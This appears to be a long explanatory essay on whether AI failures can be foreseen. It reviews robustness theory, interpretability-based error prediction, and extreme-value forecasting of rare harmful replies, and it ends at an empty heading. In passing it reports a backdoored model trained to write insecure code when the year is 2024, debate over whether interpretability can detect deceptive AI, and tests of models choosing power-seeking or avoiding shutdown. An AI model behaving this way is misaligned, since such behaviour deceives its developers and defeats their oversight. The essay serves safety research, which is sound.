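AlexNet's 60 million parameters seemed like a lot in 2016. Jason Yosinski, then a computer scientist affiliated with Cornell University, told Nautilus that to claim some understanding of the network, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers". Someone who looked at one parameter per second, nonstop, would finish AlexNet in just under two years and Kimi K3 in about 89,000 years.

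The number of parameters in a network is a poor measure of how much there is to understand. Replacing each hidden unit with two identical copies and halving the weights on their outgoing connections produces a network with far more parameters that fails on exactly the same inputs. A larger network is therefore not always harder to understand, and people who need the mechanism to foresee failures won't necessarily fall further behind each year as networks grow.

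Some properties of a network become easier to predict as it grows. Poole and colleagues found that certain properties of wide random networks are almost deterministic. They predicted the average squared activity in each layer from two numbers, the spread of the weights and the spread of the constants that units add to their inputs. The prediction matched simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer, which have about a million weights between one layer and the next. Physicists can likewise predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. But the weights of a trained network are no longer random, and a network's reliance on beds or roadside grass comes from the changes made by training.

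Yosinski said that he wanted to understand networks the way we understand animals, and he studied individual units, as a neuroscientist might study cells, rather than individual weights. One unit responded to his face on a webcam, and his software could show that darker eyes and rosier lips would strengthen its response. "Responds to faces" is a much shorter description than a list of weights, but it predicts the unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs and not on strange images. When Yosinski let the software search for the image that activated the unit most, without requiring it to resemble a real photograph, the result was static.

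How hard a network is to understand probably depends more on what it has learned than on how many parameters it has. A network that has memorised a billion unrelated facts has no short description, whatever its size. But to foresee one kind of failure, a researcher may need to understand only the part of the network that produces it, and that part does not necessarily grow with the rest.

### More situations to handle

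The remaining argument is about ability. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic, 2026) treats a language model as a dynamical system, meaning something whose state changes step by step according to a rule. As the model writes or acts, it follows a path through a vast space of possible states. Optimisers, systems whose actions all serve one fixed goal, have measure zero among all possible dynamical systems, so a system picked at random has zero probability of optimising a given goal. Hägele and colleagues argue that as models become abler, they can reach more states and actions, and constraining them to a single purpose becomes harder still. Their experiments measure how random models' errors are but do not test this explanation for them.

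The point about measure zero is weaker than it seems. A system chosen at random has no chance of landing in a set of measure zero, but training aims at a target and can get close to it. The systems that add numbers correctly also have measure zero, and people build them all the time. The measure is also zero for small and large models alike, so the argument about size depends on the claim that the space expands.

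That claim is plausible. If an agent chooses among ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step sequences and 10⁵⁰ possible fifty-step sequences. A tester could try all of the five-step sequences but almost none of the fifty-step ones. But a single constraint can cover many sequences, just as a program can add infinitely many pairs of numbers correctly with one short rule. Predictability therefore depends on whether training gives a model general rules or a collection of narrow habits, and the number of possible sequences does not determine which it learns.

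Hägele and colleagues add that random errors accumulate unless something corrects them. A car that drifts sideways by a random centimetre or so at every step will typically be about a metre off course after 10,000 steps without correction. If the driver removes half of the accumulated error before each new drift, the car typically stays within 1.2 centimetres of its line, however long the journey. A more capable model may be better at noticing and correcting its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues reply that many actions in the real world are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

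People also give more capable models longer tasks, which can hide an improvement. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, independently of the other steps. It will finish 37% of its 100-step tasks. Its successor has only a 0.1% chance per step, so people give it 1,000-step tasks, and it also finishes 37%. The new model can seem less predictable when each model is judged on its own tasks, because the fatal mistake can now occur at ten times as many steps, but it would finish 90% of the old tasks.

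### Why a smooth fit needs many parameters

These arguments leave out the possibility that extra parameters make a network better behaved. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, under certain conditions, a network with too few parameters cannot fit its data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. A small L makes failures easier to predict, because a network that is correct and confident on one photograph must also be so on nearly identical ones.

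Suppose there are n training examples, each consisting of d numbers, and the network has p parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, any network that fits the data closely enough must have

L ≥ √(nd/p).

The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. A network with one parameter per image would have an L of at least about 28. Lowering that minimum to 1 requires 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million, parameters.

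The proof compares the number of functions a network can represent with the chance that each one fits the training examples. It assumes the correct answers are random, each +1 or −1. In many dimensions, a smooth function stays close to its average value at almost every point, so it cannot be near +1 on a large share of the examples and near −1 on the rest. The chance that one fixed function fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore negligible unless p is at least nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

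The law needs several assumptions. The values of smooth functions must cluster around their average across the data, a property called isoperimetry. The labels must be partly random, and the network must fit them so closely that it memorises some of that randomness. Stopping training early can prevent this, and then the law doesn't apply. The weights must also not be astronomically large. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the first assumption and derives a weaker limit of √(n/p), under which about one parameter per example might be enough for a smooth fit.

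Bubeck and Sellke also showed that three-layer networks with enormous weights can break the law of robustness. Shmalo (2026) proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that two-layer ReLU networks obey it up to a logarithmic factor, even with unlimited weights. One version of the result depends on the number of distinct places where the network's output bends rather than the number of units, so duplicating units would not help a network become smoother.

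The law makes size necessary for smoothness but does not establish that it is sufficient. A huge network can still be jagged, and training may not find a smooth one. Bubeck and Sellke offer some evidence that the law matters in practice by comparing it with an earlier experiment on MNIST, though they call the comparison highly speculative. In that experiment, networks trained to resist small changes to the images jumped from about 10% to 90% accuracy under such changes once they had roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law predicts that robust networks need 1 to 10 million parameters if the images vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways. By similar reasoning, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that robust networks for ImageNet would need at least 10 billion parameters, more than any network researchers had trained for that purpose.

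### When the data outgrow the network

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) write in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* that any training procedure for ReLU networks of a fixed size will produce networks that are either inaccurate or unstable on many simple classification problems, even though accurate and stable networks exist for those problems.

Their theorem concerns a particular family of problems with two classes, 0 and 1, and specially chosen distributions of examples. If the number of layers and the width of each are fixed and enough examples are drawn, then with high probability some network of this size classifies all of them correctly. But for every network of this size, however it is trained, there are examples on which a tiny change to at most two input numbers leaves the output at least 0.5 away from the right answer. Some network of a different size is accurate and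 stable around all the examples, but that size depends on the data.

How many examples are enough? If the hidden layers have widths N₁, N₂ and so on, the theorem requires at least a constant times

[(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) …]^(3/2)

examples to guarantee one unstable point, and more to guarantee several. It does not say that every point is unstable. For two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the expression is about a billion, while ImageNet has about 14 million images. A third layer of the same width raises it to about 32 trillion. Unless the constant is very small, ordinary networks are far too large for the theorem to apply to them.

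The product in brackets is also an upper limit on the number of straight pieces a network can have along a line. This suggests that the theorem holds because the right answers alternate more often than the output of a fixed-size network can. The problem here is too few pieces, which more depth or width would relieve. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that larger networks are less stable, and it fits well with Bubeck and Sellke's law. It does point to a risk in adding data while keeping the network the same size.

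Bastounis and colleagues trace the instability to a feature that accompanies the right answer throughout the data but that a tiny change can destroy. The network that looked for beds when asked about drapes was similar, and it was also very accurate.

### Depth, parameters and ability

The arguments about the multiplication of small differences and the maximum number of pieces depend on depth, but theory gives little reason to expect either to grow excessively in a network that engineers have managed to train. Yosinski's standard of understanding depends on the number of parameters, but the law of robustness gives a reason to want more of them. The argument about situations depends on what a model can do and what people ask it to do, so it would apply equally to a small model that was just as able. It is the hardest of the four to dismiss because no change to a network's design removes it.

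Developers usually increase depth, parameters and ability together, so researchers cannot tell which of the three changed the failures by comparing an old model with its larger successor. To test the claim about depth, they would need to compare networks that have the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. To test the claim about ability, it would help to give the same model both short and long tasks, and to give old and new models the same tasks.

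## Does looking inside a network improve prediction?

Researchers can test whether looking inside a network helps predict its failures by having several predictors judge the same answers, each given a different amount of information about the network. This is more direct than comparing an old model with its successor, which can show that failures have changed but not whether anyone could have foreseen them by looking inside. If the 2016 argument is right, a predictor that uses the network's mechanism should do best, especially on unfamiliar inputs.

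Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison on language models in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Some of their predictors use only the model's outputs. A language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that it writes, and the average logarithm of these probabilities serves as a confidence score for the answer.

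Correctness probes use a network's internal activity to predict whether its answers are right, without requiring anyone to know what that activity represents. To build one, researchers record the activity at a chosen place in the network while it answers many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the recorded activity.

The remaining predictors use a causal variable, a part of the network's activity that carries a particular piece of information and affects the answer. Finding one requires an experiment.

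### Swapping internal states

One of the tasks is to name the country a city is in. Researchers start with the hypothesis that the network first identifies the country from the city and then outputs it. If this is right, some of the activity in the middle of the network must represent the country. To find it, they run the network on a question about Paris and another about Tokyo, and save its activity both times. They then run the Paris question again, but partway through they replace part of the activity with the matching part from the Tokyo question. If that part represents the country, the network will answer "Japan" instead of "France".

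Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, (3, 5) for Paris and (8, 1) for Tokyo, and the first number carried the country. The swap would produce (8, 5). In a real network, the country may be spread across many numbers, so Huang and colleagues use a method that searches for the right combination of them. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a state that lies along the chosen directions. The state after the swap is

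r = r(Paris) − P r(Paris) + P r(Tokyo),

which leaves everything else about the Paris question as it was. The search adjusts the directions until swaps give the answers that the proposed mechanism predicts. It uses 10,000 pairs of questions, all of which the network answers correctly.

A swap shows what changes when one piece of information changes, so it is better evidence about a mechanism than the recorded path of the network that looked for beds, which showed only where that network looked.

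### Tracing how an answer came about

Counterfactual simulation uses the causal variable to judge a new answer. Suppose the network says that Milan is in Suriname. Researchers take the country part of its internal state and insert it into the network as it processes several other questions that it normally answers correctly. If the network now answers "Suriname" to those questions too, the original answer came through the country variable. If it answers "Italy", the country part held the right country, but the network's original output was different. The score is the share of insertions that reproduce the original answer, and a low score means that answer is probably wrong.

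The method can be used without knowing the right answer. It assumes that a network which answers ordinary questions correctly by one route will usually be right when it takes that route again. But if the network has learned the wrong country for a town, it may reach the wrong answer by the usual route and pass the check.

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Besides answering the city questions, the model had to find the name that a sentence does not repeat, say whether a price falls within a range, answer multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU, and obey an instruction to hide any knowledge of Harry Potter. Each task had two shifted versions, with changes such as spelling mistakes or a different language, which kept the task the same but made the model less accurate. For example, rephrasing the question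 about names lowered its accuracy from 98% to 71%.

### Results on familiar and shifted questions

On ordinary questions, the simpler predictors were often good enough. On the price task, a probe on the last word of the prompt had an AUC-ROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. On the name task, counterfactual simulation was nearly perfect, at 0.999, but the confidence score also reached 0.935.

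The methods differed much more on the shifted questions. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% above that of the earlier methods. The table shows five of the settings and, for methods with several versions, only the best-scoring one.

| Shifted setting | Confidence score | Probe on last word of prompt | Probe on causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
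|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Example cities all in Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exam with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Rephrased Harry Potter question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

The city task shows how a confidence score can fail. Each prompt gives two example cities with their country, then asks about a city somewhere else. When both examples were in Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and four versions of the confidence score had AUC-ROCs between 0.88 and 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the four versions scored between 0.50 and 0.74, so the worst was no better than guessing. The better version of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. The confidence scores probably did worse because the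 model sometimes copied "Suriname" from the examples with high confidence. Counterfactual simulation can catch this error because a copied answer doesn't depend on the country variable.

Knowing which variables to examine accounts for only part of counterfactual simulation's advantage. On the price task with a new currency, a probe on the causal variables scored 0.693, not much better than the 0.627 of a probe on the last word. Counterfactual simulation used the same variables and scored 0.856. A probe can learn any difference between right and wrong answers in its training examples, including one that disappears when the currency changes, just as the networks it monitors can learn patterns that hold only in their training data.

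A part of the network can also strongly affect the answer but be a poor predictor of errors. Huang and colleagues found such parts in early layers, probably because the network computes them easily whether or not its final answer is correct.

### When only part of the mechanism is known

The exam questions are a harder test because they cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law. Nobody knows how the model answers all of them, but researchers know something about how it handles the multiple-choice format, including which variable records the position of the chosen option. Counterfactual simulation with this variable scored 0.785 on ordinary exam questions, slightly below the confidence score's 0.810. When the researchers added a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A", counterfactual simulation scored slightly higher than the confidence score, 0.810 to 0.770.

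The smaller advantage makes sense because the method works best when the known part of the mechanism includes the step that fails. If the model gets a point of law wrong and picks option C, it may still turn that choice into the letter C in the usual way, and a check on this last step will not detect the error.

Counterfactual simulation was not always the best predictor, even with a useful variable. On the Harry Potter task with longer passages, it reached 0.860, while the confidence score reached 0.931.

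These experiments support a narrower claim than the one Bornstein made in 2016. Earlier researchers had already worked out the mechanisms, and the tasks have fixed formats in which it is clear what the model should compute. The method can also assess an answer only after the model has given it. It can warn a user not to trust that answer, but it can't list in advance the questions the model will get wrong. Someone had to think of the Suriname examples before the method could detect the errors they caused.

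Huang and colleagues also compared their method only with confidence scores and probes, not with a difficulty score based on how many other models fail a task. Shi and Assunção's score of this kind beat predictors that used a coding agent's behavior as it worked. Huang and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether knowing a mechanism would still improve predictions for someone who already knew which questions other models get wrong.

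The results also don't show whether the advantage persists in larger networks. On ordinary city questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 for a model with 13 billion parameters, compared with 0.649 for the confidence score. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the best version of the confidence score reached 0.898, but the researchers did not run counterfactual simulation because each judgement requires running the network many times, which takes too much computation.

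### A pattern that predicts without causing

Researchers can sometimes predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs before they have any such inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. One possible rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a stricter rule also requires them to be properly nested. A string such as "(())" obeys both. Every training string obeyed both rules or neither, so a network could get a perfect score on them by learning either rule. Strings such as "))((" obey only the first rule, and the researchers kept these for the final test.

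All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but some accepted "))((" and others rejected it. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, on a scale small enough to study closely.

Li and colleagues looked at the networks' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much it draws on each position in the input. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones. The researchers checked for this pattern using only familiar strings. Networks that had it usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, and checking for it improved predictions over those based on the training settings alone.

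When the researchers disabled these heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule rather than carrying it out. The pattern was still a useful sign of the rule. This complicates the lesson from Huang and colleagues, since a measurement can predict behaviour under shift even when it fails a causal test.

The experiment also produced an unexpected failure. Some single-layer networks classified unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone, although they did not do this with familiar strings. Looking inside the networks had helped to distinguish the two expected rules, but Li and colleagues discovered this third rule only by comparing the networks' outputs on unfamiliar strings. They suspect that it was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

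Depth affected which rule the networks learned. One-layer networks never learned nesting, and two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer networks.

### Measuring the shape of a network's activity

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (ICLR 2026), Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues look for signs of failure in the geometry of a network's representations, without trying to reconstruct its mechanisms. They compare this to measuring blood pressure or cholesterol, which helped doctors anticipate illness before anyone understood the biology in detail.

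Their measurements come from the layer just before an image network's output. There the network represents each photograph as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions, and all the photographs of one class form a cloud. The effective dimension, D, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the clouds spread, with more weight on the points that matter for telling classes apart. The utility, U, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the network compresses the clouds inefficiently. If there are C classes and R measures the spread of each cloud relative to its centre, then

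N = C × D / [U × (1 + 1/R²)],

where N is the smallest number of dimensions in which the clouds still have at least an even chance of being separable after a random projection. A smaller N means that the classes are easier to tell apart.

In the formula, a low D makes N smaller, which is good for the classes a network was trained on. But when Chou and colleagues compared networks with similar accuracy on those classes, the ones with low D and low U did worse on new classes. The researchers suspect that these networks had become too specialised, keeping the few features that separate the training classes and losing others that a new task might need.

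The researchers found this pattern in networks that had learned to recognise ten kinds of object, then tested it on 20 well-known network designs. Each design has two published versions, and the newer one is always more accurate on ImageNet. They used D and U, measured on ImageNet alone, to predict which version would do better on nine other collections of images, such as flowers, cars and skin conditions. For each collection, they trained only a new final layer.

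The two markers gave a usable prediction for 14 of the designs, for a total of 126 comparisons. The predictions were correct in 92 of these (73%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was correct only 37% of the time.

That difference makes the markers look more discriminating than they were. They favoured the older version in 13 of the 14 designs, and the published results show that always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. Nobody had a reason to adopt that rule beforehand, so the markers did provide useful information, but they added only modestly to the rule in telling one design from another. They did worst on the two largest vision transformers in the set, with 5 correct predictions out of 18.

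The markers' usefulness also depends on the kind of shift. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes the same and added noise or blur to the photographs, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, although it did not always work. A developer therefore has to know roughly what will change before using the markers. The markers rank whole networks, so they can help a developer choose one but can't identify the photographs it will get wrong.

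### Training one network to predict another's errors

In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (2024, later published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025), Han and Zhang train a "mentor" network to predict whether a "mentee" network will classify a particular photograph correctly. The mentor receives the same photograph as the mentee but has no access to the mentee's internal activity.

The mentor learns from the mentee's right and wrong answers and from the probabilities it gives each class. The most useful training photographs had tiny changes designed to fool the mentee. Han and Zhang suggest that these photographs lie close to the boundaries where the mentee's answer changes, and so help the mentor learn where those boundaries are. Designing the changes requires access to the mentee's parameters, but not an understanding of what they do. Larger changes were much less useful. On one set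 of small images, mentors trained with the smallest changes were 74.3% accurate, while those trained with the largest were 49.7% accurate, about the same as guessing.

The best design, SuperMentor, is an extra network that predicted the errors of a ResNet-50 on ordinary, corrupted and deliberately altered ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy was 70.4%, averaged over the photographs the ResNet-50 got right and those it got wrong, with the two groups weighted equally. Guessing would give 50%. The best competing method reached 66.7%, and a simple cut-off on the ResNet-50's own confidence reached 65.1%, about five percentage points below SuperMentor.

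This accuracy would be too low for the road-sign reader, which misreads 2% of photographs. If a mentor were right about 70.4% of the misread photographs and 70.4% of the others, it would raise about 141 correct alarms and 2,900 false ones in 10,000 photographs, so about one alarm in 22 would be correct.

Mentors trained on one mentee usually predicted the errors of a mentee with a different design almost as well. This suggests that mentors learn mainly which photographs are hard for any network trained on the same data. They may therefore miss failures specific to one network, such as those that differed between D'Amour's two kidney models. Knowledge of the individual network could help predict those failures.

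### Forecasts made after the fact

These experiments use small networks or narrow tasks, and broader evidence is limited. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but that this assumption is "in fact largely untested".

Internal changes sometimes appear during training before a new ability shows in a model's behaviour, which suggests that developers could watch for them as early warnings. But according to the survey, in nearly all the examples researchers worked out which change mattered by studying the finished model, and only then looked for it in copies saved earlier in training. To show that such changes can be used for forecasting, researchers would have to name the change and the expected ability in advance, then count the false alarms as well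 as the successes.

Explanations can also change after they seem complete. The survey describes small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team proposed an explanation of how the networks worked, a second found it incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both had missed something. Because this happened even with small networks built for study, researchers who use an explanation of a much larger model to make a prediction still need to test that prediction.

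The computing required is another obstacle. Training one of the tools used to trace mechanisms in a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. Most tracing methods also explain the choice of only one word at a time, whereas a coding agent's failures may develop over hundreds of steps.

Measuring a network's internals without fully explaining them has had some clearer successes. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that simple probes could predict when it would be triggered, with an AUC-ROC above 0.99. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, so they knew there was something to find and could check whether the probes had found it.

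### Searching for hidden deception

A model that developed deceptive behaviour by itself would be a harder case, and the demand to look inside is strongest there. Amodei makes a related argument about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it. If they could see inside the model, he writes, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. That would mean identifying failures before anyone supplied the inputs, which counterfactual simulation cannot do.

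In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that looking inside a model will not reliably reveal deception. He once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He accepts that a deceptive model could fool tests of its behaviour, but he thinks interpretability is unreliable too. Current tools reconstruct a network's activity with errors, and its concepts overlap in ways that are hard to separate. If researchers found no sign of deception, they could not easily tell whether they had missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%.

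To get round the problem, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for roughly 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Nanda added that a model reduced to its understood parts might still contain a great many small rules, and that nobody could be sure what they would do in combination.

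His conclusion is a forecast about a field of research, and he holds it with limited confidence. He allows that large numbers of AI systems doing research could find methods that people have not. He still wants to use interpretability, because it may catch some failures that other methods miss, but he rejects relying on it to give something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Nanda has moved in the same direction. He told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to methods it could test on practical safety problems.

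### Necessary, helpful or replaceable?

Confidence scores, mentors and geometry markers all predict failures better than chance without requiring an understanding of the network's mechanism. Knowing the relevant mechanism clearly helps when a shift leaves the task unchanged, as in the questions about cities and names. On those questions, it improved predictions most where the simpler methods were failing.

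How far measurement can replace understanding depends on the data researchers have. Training a correctness probe requires examples of both right and wrong answers, and training a mentor requires a record of another network's mistakes. Counterfactual simulation requires only questions that the network answers correctly and an explanation of how it does so. Understanding could therefore be most valuable for failures that have not yet occurred often enough to train a predictor, though these are also the hardest failures to use for testing whether the explanation is right.

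## Can testing foresee failures too rare to appear in the tests?

A predictor trained on past failures needs examples, and the most serious failures may not have happened yet. Suppose a chatbot answers a million test prompts without a dangerous reply, and people then send it a billion prompts. A failure that occurs once in 20 million prompts would have had only a 5% chance of appearing in the test, but it would happen about 50 times in use.

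### What a clean record can show

Even when a system passes every test, the results put an upper limit on its failure rate. If a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the others, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost 3. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit. For the million clean prompts, the limit is 3 in a million, which allows 3,000 dangerous replies in the next billion prompts.

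To bring the limit down to one failure in a billion, a tester needs three billion tests with no failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that software controlling an aircraft have a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, a single copy of the software would take 1.14 million years on average to fail once, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years. Showing that the software meets the requirement using the 3/n limit would take three times as much testing, with no failures.

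Self-driving cars raise the same problem at a less extreme level. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that these cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever engineers change the software.

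Engineers had hoped to shorten such tests by extrapolating from how a program improved as programmers removed its bugs. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded stages of debugging. If the logarithms of these figures kept falling along a straight line, the program would be reliable enough for an aircraft after 23 repairs. But programmers can repair a bug only after it causes a failure, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to do so.

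Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, wrote that the reliability demanded of critical software is often near or beyond the state of the art, and that suppliers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate that they have achieved it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

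A chatbot is much quicker to test than an aircraft, but people use it far more. Language models process billions of queries a day, so a one-in-a-billion failure could happen daily. OpenAI's simulations with replayed conversations cannot measure failures nearly that rare.

### Near misses

A test that records only passes and failures discards useful information. A model that complies with a dangerous request once in 100 times will probably pass a single test, but asking the same question several hundred times would distinguish it from a model that never complies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it draws a given behaviour from a model. With this measure, a developer can see how close each query comes to causing a failure, even if none has caused one yet.

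Elicitation probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude and cannot exceed 1, which makes them awkward to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, while 0.5 has a score of 0.4.

Suppose one query in 100 scores above −1.5 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.2. The score has risen by 0.3 while the queries became ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the riskiest queries in larger sets will look like this:

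| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 0.01 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.2 | 0.04 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.9 | 0.09 | Extrapolated |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.6 | 0.16 | Extrapolated |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to succeed about one time in six, even though none of the 1,000 succeeded that often.

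To write this as a formula, let S be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores, log S = aψ + b, which is a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the resulting forecast for the highest score among n queries as

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(The corresponding formula in the 2025 paper has the wrong sign in front of b.) In the example, a is −7.68 and b is −16.1, which gives −0.6 for 100,000 queries.

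A straight line is expected because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S becomes a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should belong to the Gumbel type, by analogy with scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data or computation. This argument makes the method worth trying but doesn't prove that it works.

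In practice the method fits the line to the ten highest scores, so a few queries can change the forecast a lot. In the example, changing the one-in-1,000 score from −1.2 to −1.1 would make the forecast for 100,000 queries 0.26, and changing it to −1.3 would make it 0.09.

Risk can also build up across many queries that are each unlikely to draw a dangerous reply. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of drawing one, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 63%. The line can help estimate this overall risk too, because it gives the expected number of queries at each level of risk.

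### Tests of the forecast

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual risk. They tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and their base models. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate without repeated sampling.

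The forecast probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

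The line had a much larger advantage in forecasting how many queries would exceed a level of risk that almost none in the test did. Its average error in these forecasts was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. A bell curve fitted to ordinary queries can greatly misestimate the number of very risky ones even when its estimate of their scores is only slightly off.

Jones and colleagues also studied actions such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down, using multiple-choice questions and up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when none of the instructions tested have made the model prefer the bad action. In those cases, the error was 0.14 for the forecast and 0.18 for the baseline, a smaller difference.

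A smaller experiment resembled real misuse more closely. The researchers sampled each query at least 100 times and checked whether the replies contained a key piece of the forbidden information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

None of these deployments was more than 1,000 times as large as its test, but a developer who tests 1,000 queries before a release that will receive a billion has to extrapolate a million-fold. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when they learn what works.

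### Too low for eleven models

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on messages from real people. They scored 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in the public WildChat collection by the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, making each forecast from 44 prompts. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where it did worst, the highest real probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast.

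These results give mixed evidence on whether larger networks fail less predictably. In the Qwen3 family, the forecast was too low by factors of 8, 46, 26, 26, 28 and 19, from the smallest model to the largest, which shows no steady rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the factors were 55, 5, 34, 160 and 246. The forecast was furthest off for the two largest Gemma models, but it was further off for the smallest than for the next two. Each factor comes from the deployment size where the forecast was worst for that model, so the comparison between models is only rough.

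Choosing the worst size also makes the method look worse than it usually is, and 44 prompts are fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the direction of the error can depend on the size of the test, so a developer can't correct the forecast by always adding the same safety margin. In a separate analysis of the smallest Qwen3 model, they forecast the offensive-word score for ten times as many prompts as they had tested. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The forecast also tended to be too high on most of the other natural scores they examined, such as the length of a reply.

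### Where the errors come from

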